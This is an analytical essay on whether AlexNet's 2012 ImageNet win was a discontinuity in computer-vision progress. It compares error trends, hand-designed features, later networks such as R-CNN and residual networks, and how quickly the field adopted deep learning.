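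Chance in the choice of photographs matters much less, since it could change the raw jump only to between 2.4 and 3.7 years.

Whether the flat trend is the right one depends on why the older methods' scores stopped falling in 2012. A likely reason is that the 2012 test was harder. If it raised the error of ISI's program by the same proportion as it raised a single AlexNet's, the program's 26.2% corresponds to 26.2 × 17.0/18.2 = 24.5% on the 2010 photographs. The older methods' error would then have fallen from 28.2% to 25.7% and then to 24.5%, which means they were still improving, but more slowly.

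AlexNet's 17.0% came 3.9 years earlier than a line through those three errors would predict on the raw scale, 5.1 years earlier on the logarithmic scale and 6.6 on the reciprocal. These figures are close to AI Impacts' figures. The correction assumes that the newer categories were equally hard for both methods. If dog breeds were particularly hard for hand-designed features, ISI's equivalent error would be lower still, and the older methods would have made more progress. So the flat trend, and the very long jumps that follow from it, probably result from comparing different tests.

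### How far Fisher vectors still had to go

Later results with hand-designed features provide another check. In *Deep Fisher Networks for Large-Scale Image Classification*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), who were all on Oxford's 2012 team, asked whether Fisher vectors would also benefit from several layers.

An ordinary Fisher vector summarizes a whole photograph. Their program first calculated many Fisher vectors, each for a small window of the photograph, and used the labels to learn how to compress each one into a much shorter list of numbers. It then treated these lists as new measurements and built a second layer of Fisher vectors from them. A linear classifier then classified the photograph from the result. The program still started from SIFT and color measurements of image patches.

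In 2013, the deep Fisher network had a top-5 error of about 21% on the 2010 photographs. That was almost 5 points better than Sánchez and Perronnin's 2011 result and about 4 points worse than a single AlexNet's 17.0%. The older features were still improving at about their earlier rate, since extending the trend from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.7% in 2011 gives 20.7% for 2013. At that rate, they would have needed another one and a half to two years to reach 17.0%, which would put AlexNet two and a half to three years ahead. The raw calculation on the same photographs suggests a similar lead.

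This is imperfect evidence of what would have happened without AlexNet. By 2013 the Oxford researchers knew what a deep network could do, and they added the extra layer to try to give Fisher vectors one of its advantages. Without that example they might have tried something else, or tried the same thing later. On the other hand, most of the field's effort was already moving away from hand-designed features, which might have improved faster if more researchers had been working on them.

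### Was it a discontinuity?

AI Impacts' figures appear to be the only published attempt to express AlexNet's jump as years of earlier progress, and other writers have reached a different conclusion without them. The Entropic Thoughts post *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* plots the scores of individual entries and marks those that used deep learning. According to the post, the one or two such entries in 2012 were "so far above the ceiling implied by the traditional techniques" that almost everyone switched to deep learning a year later.

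AI Impacts compares AlexNet with the record expected from the earlier trend, while the blog post compares it with the other teams' results that year. The second comparison does not need a trend, which is an advantage when the contest is only two years old. AlexNet's 16.4% error was about 7.5 standard deviations below the average of the next four best teams.

That measure is fragile too. A fifth team, from INRIA and XRCE, entered an experimental classifier with an error of 34.5%. Including it more than doubles the standard deviation and leaves AlexNet only 3.7 standard deviations below the average, but one team's poor entry should not make the winner's result less remarkable. The old features had also not reached their limit, since the deep Fisher network used them to get about halfway from Sánchez and Perronnin's score to AlexNet's.

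The blog post also calls the period before 2012 "years of nothing" in object detection. PASCAL's detection scores had been rising slowly, though, so the phrase overstates the contrast with what followed.

The best error rate can drop sharply from one year to the next even when no method improves abruptly. Suppose one method's error falls from 28% to 26% to 24% over three years, while another's falls from 46% to 31% to 16%. Someone who sees only the best score each year sees 28%, 26% and 16%. Something like this may have happened at ImageNet, but nobody published a convolutional network's error on its 1,000 categories in 2010 or 2011. The hardware for such a network existed in 2011, so part of the drop may reflect when a capable team first entered.

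Results on a larger version of ImageNet, with about 10,000 categories, make AlexNet's jump look less exceptional. In 2011, Sánchez and Perronnin's Fisher vectors raised the best top-1 accuracy from about 6.4% to 16.7%. Google's network then reached 19.2%, and by the autumn of 2012 the best published figure was 21.9%. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported 32.6% for a version of AlexNet with one more convolutional layer. This gain of 10.7 points was only slightly larger than the 10.3 points from Fisher vectors a year earlier. AlexNet's gain looks bigger in top-5 error, which fell from 60.9% to 40.9%, but the earlier jump has no comparable top-5 figure.

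Human performance is a yardstick that does not depend on the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* lists an error of 5.1% for the better of two people who classified the contest's photographs. The 2011 record was 20.7 percentage points above that person's score, and AlexNet closed 9.4 points of that gap, or 45%, in one contest. The improvement from 2010 to 2011 had closed about a tenth of the gap that existed in 2010.

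## The move to deep learning, 2013 to 2015

AlexNet held the ImageNet record for one year. In the 2013 contest nine teams had an error below its 16.4%, and the winner, a new company called Clarifai, reached 11.7%. The winning error then fell to 6.7% in 2014 and 3.6% in 2015. None of these winners was the Toronto team, so it is unclear whether AlexNet's own score or the rush to use its method was the larger change.

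### Who entered in 2013

Russakovsky and colleagues counted 24 teams in 2013, compared with 21 in the three earlier contests combined. This overstates the growth a little, because the organizers added a detection task that year and six of the 24 teams entered only that task. In classification, the number of teams rose from six to 18.

Of the 18 classification teams described in ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013*, 16 reported using a convolutional network, as AlexNet had. Only Toronto had used one the year before. The exceptions in 2013 were the University of Tokyo, which kept its Fisher vectors, and a two-person team that included a high school student. That team combined 15 types of features and had an error of 82.0%.

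Several teams acknowledged the Toronto group's work. Adobe's team based its program on the Toronto paper, and Orange Labs referred to the success of "Hinton's team" in 2012 before describing its own network. The National University of Singapore's team thanked Krizhevsky for sharing his code.

A convolutional network did not guarantee a good score. Seven of the 16 teams had errors above AlexNet's, and three of those did worse than Tokyo's Fisher vectors, at 24.4%. A team from Saint Petersburg replaced the last layer of one of its networks with a different type of classifier and got an error of 99.5%, the same as random guessing.

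The typical team still improved a great deal. The median of the teams' best errors fell 9.4 points, from 27.0% in 2012 to 17.6% in 2013, which is as much as AlexNet had lowered the record a year earlier. But the median depends heavily on who enters. It fell even more between 2010 and 2011, when most of the weaker teams stayed away.

### Old and new methods in the same laboratory

Differences between teams' results reflect skill as well as method, so results from laboratories that ran both methods on the same test are more informative.

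| Laboratory, 2013 | Hand-designed features | Convolutional networks | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 23.1% | 17.7% (one network) | 15.2% |
| National University of Singapore | 22.4% | 15.0% (six networks) | 14.0% |

Oxford's error had been 27.0% in 2012. Its deep Fisher network, which still started from SIFT and color features, would have lowered this by 3.9 points. Its convolutional network, a copy of AlexNet with fewer filters, was another 5.4 points better, and multiplying the two networks' probabilities lowered the error by 2.5 more. For example, if the convolutional network assigns 50% to husky and 40% to Eskimo dog, and the Fisher network assigns them 20% and 60%, the products are 0.10 and 0.24, so the combined prediction is Eskimo dog.

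The Singapore team entered an extended version of the program that had won PASCAL's classification task in 2012. The team then lowered the error of its combined programs from 14.0% to 13.0% by correcting their outputs for each photograph and retraining with the validation photographs.

The Amsterdam team cut its error from 29.6% to 14.3% by abandoning its old method for classification. Its main entry combined several networks modeled on AlexNet, with 76 million weights. The team also submitted an entry that ran its tests entirely on an iPhone 5s, at two photographs per second. That entry's error was 16.6%, almost the same as the previous year's winning score.

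The gaps between the methods in these two laboratories, 5.4 and 7.4 points, were smaller than AlexNet's lead of 9.75 points in 2012, partly because the older features had improved. The best error without a neural network fell from 26.2% to 22.4% in a year, and this time the test had not changed. That drop of 3.8 points was larger than the 2.4-point fall in the record in 2011. Researchers who stayed with hand-designed features were still making progress, but even when specialists used those features, the error was now higher than with neural networks.

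The change was slower in detection. Amsterdam won that task in 2013 with color SIFT measurements and a new encoding, and used a convolutional network only to estimate which objects a photograph was likely to contain. Its mAP was 22.6, while the entries that relied mainly on convolutional networks scored between 1.0 and 19.4.

### One jump or a steeper slope?

The table gives each year's lowest classification error rate among entries that used only the supplied photographs. The 2014 and 2015 error rates are from ImageNet's official results.

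| Year | Winner | Error | Fall in points | Fall in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners | 28.2% | – | – |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 4.7 | 28% |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | 6.7% | 5.1 | 43% |
| 2015 | Microsoft (MSRA) | 3.6% | 3.1 | 46% |

The 2012 fall in error stands out when measured in percentage points, and the falls in later years were smaller. As a proportion of the previous year's error, however, the falls in 2014 and 2015 were larger than the 2012 fall, and 2012 was the first of four years of rapid progress.

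Proportional reductions in error are the better guide here, because gains in points have to shrink as the error approaches zero. AlexNet's 9.4-point gain eliminated 36% of the remaining mistakes, but the same gain in 2013 would have required eliminating 57%.

If ImageNet error had kept falling by 9% a year after 2011, it would have been about 18.1% in 2015. If it had dropped as it did with AlexNet in 2012 and then gone back to falling by 9% a year, it would have been about 12.6% in 2015. The actual error that year was 3.6%. AlexNet's drop therefore reduced the expected 2015 error by a factor of 1.4, and the faster progress afterward reduced it by a further factor of 3.5.

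When the same calculation is done in percentage points, AlexNet's jump accounts for more of the fall in error than the later acceleration does, 7.0 points compared with 5.6. If the error had kept falling by 2.4 points a year, it would have reached 16.2% in 2015 without the jump and 9.2% with it.

Both calculations are uncertain because the old rate is based on a single year. The hand-designed features of 2013 provide a check, as they had improved by 14% in a year on an unchanged test. Even at that rate, AlexNet's 16.4% error would have fallen only to 10.3% by 2015.

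Changes in the data cannot explain the faster fall in error, because the classification photographs were the same as in 2012, according to ImageNet (2015). Chance cannot explain it either, because the 99.9% confidence intervals for the winners' error rates don't overlap. They are 11.4% to 12.1% for 2013 and 6.4% to 6.9% for 2014. Teams may have learned a little about the test by entering every year, but this seems unlikely to have removed almost four-fifths of the mistakes.

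AI Impacts used human performance to measure how fast the programs improved. Five people who tried the task without training had a median error of 19%, but they were the group's own researchers and a few friends, not a random sample. AlexNet was the first program in the contest to do better. Three years later, Microsoft's program beat the 5.1% error rate of the more accurate of the two trained annotators.

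### How later networks lowered the error

In 2013, a single Clarifai network had an error of 12.5%, compared with 18.2% for a single AlexNet. A larger network or longer training does not explain the improvement. Clarifai's network had 65 million weights, about as many as AlexNet's 60 million, and trained for ten days on one graphics card, while AlexNet took the equivalent of ten to twelve. Clarifai's card may have been faster, but the company's founder, Matthew Zeiler, credited a method for displaying what each part of a network responds to, which he used to choose a better design.

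The gains of 2014 came with deeper networks. AlexNet had eight layers with learned weights. Google's winning network had 22, and Oxford's networks, which came second with an error of 7.3%, had up to 19. Most of the layers in Oxford's networks used 3-by-3 filters. Two such layers in a row cover a 5-by-5 neighborhood with 2 × 9 = 18 weights for each pair of input and output channels, compared with 25 for a single layer of 5-by-5 filters. The extra layer also lets the network represent more complex patterns. One 16-layer Oxford network had an error of 8.4% on its own.

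Microsoft's 2015 network had 152 layers, and error signals could easily shrink to almost nothing as they passed back through that many. In a residual network such as this one, each block of layers calculates a change F(x) and adds it to its input x. The slope of the output, x + F(x), is 1 + F′(x), so the signal can still pass back through the block when F′(x) is close to zero.

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* describes its network as deeper than Oxford's but less complex. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) showed the winning error rates since 2010 in their contest slides, *Deep Residual Learning*, under the heading "Revolution of Depth." The heading fits 2014 and 2015 better than 2013.

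### Using the network for other tasks

*DeCAF* (Donahue, Jia and colleagues, October 2013) showed that a network trained on ImageNet was also useful for tasks it had not been trained on. This made the progress relevant outside the contest, where few people would have cared about better accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 categories alone.

The Berkeley group trained its own copy of AlexNet on the contest's photographs and then froze the weights. For a new task, the group passed each photograph through the network and used the 4,096 outputs of one of the last hidden layers as a description of the photograph, much as older programs used a Fisher vector. It then trained only a linear classifier on these descriptions, using the new task's labels.

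| Task | Best earlier accuracy | With DeCAF features |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101, objects in 101 categories | 84.3% | 86.9% |
| Caltech-UCSD, species of birds | 56.8% | 65.0% |
| SUN-397, types of scenes | 38.0% | 40.9% |

The gains on Caltech-101 and the scenes were under 3 points, but they were impressive because they took so little work. The earlier records on both tests came from programs that combined many hand-designed features with a more elaborate classifier, while Donahue and colleagues used one set of features and a linear classifier. The scenes were also a hard test because the network had learned to name objects, not places such as abbeys and diners.

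The clearest comparison of features comes from the bird images. An existing program that found the parts of each bird and described them with older features reached 51.0% accuracy. Replacing those features with the network's, while keeping the same part-finding step, raised accuracy to 65.0%.

The comparison was not entirely fair to the older methods, since DeCAF drew on more than a million labeled ImageNet photographs and they did not. But the point of the experiment was that a researcher with 30 photographs per category could now benefit from labels someone else had paid for.

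Other groups soon found the same. In March 2014, *CNN Features off-the-shelf* applied simple classifiers to the features of a network that New York University had built for the 2013 contest. The classifiers did well on a range of tasks against systems that specialists had tuned, and the paper concluded that convolutional networks were now "the primary candidate in essentially any visual recognition task."

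### R-CNN and the argument from Florence

One objection at the 2012 workshop was that success in naming the main object in a photograph might not extend to finding every object in it. In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) called this the central issue of the debate and set out to settle it on PASCAL, where detection had improved only slowly. Jitendra Malik, a co-author, had told Hinton what it would take to convince vision researchers.

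Their program, R-CNN, works in five steps:

1. It proposes about 2,000 regions of the photograph that might contain an object, using the segmentation method that Amsterdam had developed for its PASCAL entries.
2. It stretches or squeezes each region to 227 by 227 pixels, whatever its shape.
3. It passes each one through AlexNet and keeps 4,096 outputs.
4. A linear classifier for each category scores the region, and the program discards regions that overlap a higher-scoring one too much.
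5. A small additional model adjusts the edges of the remaining boxes.

PASCAL had too few photographs to train such a network from scratch, so the Berkeley group trained it on ImageNet first and then continued training on PASCAL's regions, a procedure called fine-tuning. They replaced the last layer, which had 1,000 outputs, with a new one for PASCAL's 20 categories and the background. They started fine-tuning with gradient descent steps a tenth of the original size so that the network would not lose what it had learned.

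The paper appeared in November 2013, and these scores on PASCAL's 2010 test are from its revision of October 2014:

| Program | mAP |
|---|---|
| Deformable part model | 33.4 |
| Amsterdam's regions with visual words | 35.1 |
| Best earlier program | 40.4 |
| R-CNN without the adjustment of boxes | 50.2 |
| R-CNN | 53.7 |

Amsterdam's program and R-CNN used the same method to propose regions, so R-CNN's 15.1-point lead (50.2 to 35.1) came from its network's features, the ImageNet labels used to train that network, and the new classifiers. On the 2012 test, R-CNN scored 53.3, compared with 40.9 for that year's contest winner.

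Girshick and colleagues also tested the network without fine-tuning, using only what it had learned from ImageNet. Its features gave an mAP of up to 46.2 on the 2007 test, well above the part model's 33.7. Fine-tuning raised the best result to 54.2, and adjusting the boxes raised it to 58.5. Features from the last convolutional layer, which needs only 6% of the network's weights, scored 44.2 without fine-tuning, so most of what carried over from ImageNet was in the convolutional layers.

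The result answered the objection from Florence, but simply replacing SIFT with a network would not have been enough, because how a team used the network made a large difference. Several teams had tried networks in ImageNet's 2013 detection task, with poor results. R-CNN later scored 31.4 on the same test, against 24.3 for the next-best program, which also used a convolutional network.

A year later, the winning mAP in ImageNet's detection task had almost doubled, from 22.6 to 43.9. The organizers had enlarged the training set, and the winner also used the classification photographs. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated, from programs trained on both the smaller and the larger sets, that each addition raised the score by 1 to 4 points. By that estimate, better methods account for most of the 21-point gain. The 2015 winner reached 62.1.

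### Why copying was cheap

Training a network like AlexNet from scratch took specialist knowledge and many trial runs. By the end of 2013, most researchers no longer needed to do it. Krizhevsky had released his GPU code, and with his help Donahue and colleagues extended it to train their own copy of AlexNet. They then released their program and all the trained weights.

Their program could run a trained network without a graphics card, processing about 40 photographs per second on an ordinary computer with eight processor cores. At that speed, calculating features for all 11,540 of PASCAL's labeled photographs from 2012 would take about five minutes. Fine-tuning needed a graphics card, but Girshick and colleagues fine-tuned R-CNN for ImageNet's detection task in 13 hours on just one.

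Berkeley entered a copy of AlexNet in the 2013 contest, where it had an error of 19.2%, compared with 18.2% for a single AlexNet a year earlier. The group wrote that it entered to promote a publicly available implementation.

Improvements could now spread quickly because researchers could download trained networks. After the 2014 contest, the R-CNN group downloaded the weights of Oxford's 16-layer network and used them in place of AlexNet's. R-CNN's mAP on PASCAL's 2007 test rose from 58.5 to 66.0. This 7.5-point gain is about as large as the gap between the part model and the best earlier program on the 2010 test. But the new network took about seven times as long to process each region.

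R-CNN spread in the same way. At least eight of the 13 other official teams in ImageNet's 2014 detection task used its approach or cited it as a key reference. One of them won among teams that trained only on the supplied detection data. Russakovsky and colleagues reported a record 36 teams and 123 entries that year, and almost all the teams used convolutional networks. Of the 22 teams that competed in classification with the supplied photographs, 15 beat AlexNet's 2012 score and nine beat the winning score of 2013.

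### Companies join in

In March 2013, five months after the contest results, Google bought DNNresearch, the small company that Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever had founded. In December, Facebook hired Yann LeCun to lead a new AI laboratory. The methods were public, so both companies were paying for people who knew how to train these networks.

NEC had won the contest in 2010 and Xerox in 2011, but the role of companies grew. Google won in 2014. Szegedy's *Building a deeper understanding of images* described that victory and listed DNNresearch, by then part of Google, as the 2012 winner. His team included Yangqing Jia, who had co-written DeCAF, and Pierre Sermanet, who had competed for New York University the year before. Microsoft won in 2015. According to ImageNet, NVIDIA and IBM supplied computing to registered teams that year.

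### The score or the adoption?

Timing is the main reason to treat AlexNet's score as the event that started the move to deep learning. Convolutional networks had been winning smaller contests since 2011, speech researchers had already changed their methods, and the July preprint had reported a record on ImageNet, yet AlexNet was the only neural network in the 2012 contest. A year after it won, 16 of 18 teams used one, and several named AlexNet as their model. Girshick's group, which had no part in the victory, credited Krizhevsky and his coauthors with reviving interest in convolutional networks.

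The size of the win probably mattered too, because a half-point win might not have seemed worth the work of switching to convolutional networks. Teams in this contest had always copied winners, and Tokyo and Oxford both used Fisher vectors the year after XRCE won with them. But a vision laboratory could adopt Fisher vectors and keep SIFT and its usual classifiers, whereas a convolutional network required new code, new hardware and a lot of unfamiliar trial and error.

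The opposing argument is that AlexNet was one step and that the people and money it attracted produced most of the later progress. The size of the improvements supports this, since the error rate fell by a much larger proportion between 2012 and 2015 than it did with AlexNet. Different people also won the later competitions, using improvements that AlexNet lacked, such as greater depth and residual blocks.

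It is harder to show that the number of people caused the gains. More entrants produce a better winner even if nobody has a new idea, because the best of 18 attempts is usually better than the best of six. If only six of the 18 classification teams of 2013, picked at random, had taken part, the winning error would have averaged 13.0% instead of 11.7%. The extra entrants would then explain about a quarter of that year's 4.7-point fall. This estimate leaves out what the teams learned from each other, which was probably more important. Zeiler, for example, tested his visualization method at New York University before winning with it at Clarifai.

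Money explains even less of the first year's progress, since Clarifai trained each of its winning networks on a single graphics card. Money may have mattered more by 2014 and 2015, when Google and Microsoft won, but the contest results do not show how much of their success came from their computers and how much from the researchers they hired.

The two positions can be reconciled. AlexNet's score best explains when researchers changed methods, and their later work best explains how far the error had fallen by 2015. It is still uncertain how long the change would have taken without AlexNet. New York University's researchers had the experience to enter a convolutional network, and in 2013 three teams from the university and Zeiler's company had errors of 11.7%, 13.5% and 14.2%. They might have started the same shift a year or so later. But the two teams with the lowest errors used dropout and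 made random patches and reflections of the training photographs, as the Toronto team had, so their scores do not show what they would have achieved without its example.

### What an observer could have seen in 2013

Early signs of adoption were mixed. Google's purchase of the Toronto team's company in March 2013 showed that one large company valued the team, but not that other laboratories could repeat its result. In June, CVPR, the leading vision conference, gave its best-paper award to a faster way of running deformable part models for 100,000 categories. Judging by that award, hand-designed features still seemed secure.

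The stronger signs came in the last three months of the year. DeCAF showed that the features worked on other tasks, R-CNN showed that they worked for detection, and the contest results showed how many teams had switched. The number of adopters was the easiest contest figure to count but also the easiest to misread, because many researchers can adopt a method that turns out to be a fad. The results from Oxford and Singapore were better evidence because both laboratories were experts in the older methods and had a strong incentive to make them look good, yet they got much lower errors from networks they had used for a year at most.

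An observer who took these signs seriously could have made a fairly good forecast. The winning error fell by an average of 33% a year from 2011 to 2013, and continuing at that rate would have given 7.9% for 2014 and 5.3% for 2015. Someone who treated AlexNet as a one-time jump and expected a return to the earlier rate of 9% a year would have predicted 10.7% and 9.8%. The actual winning errors were 6.7% and 3.6%, lower than both forecasts.
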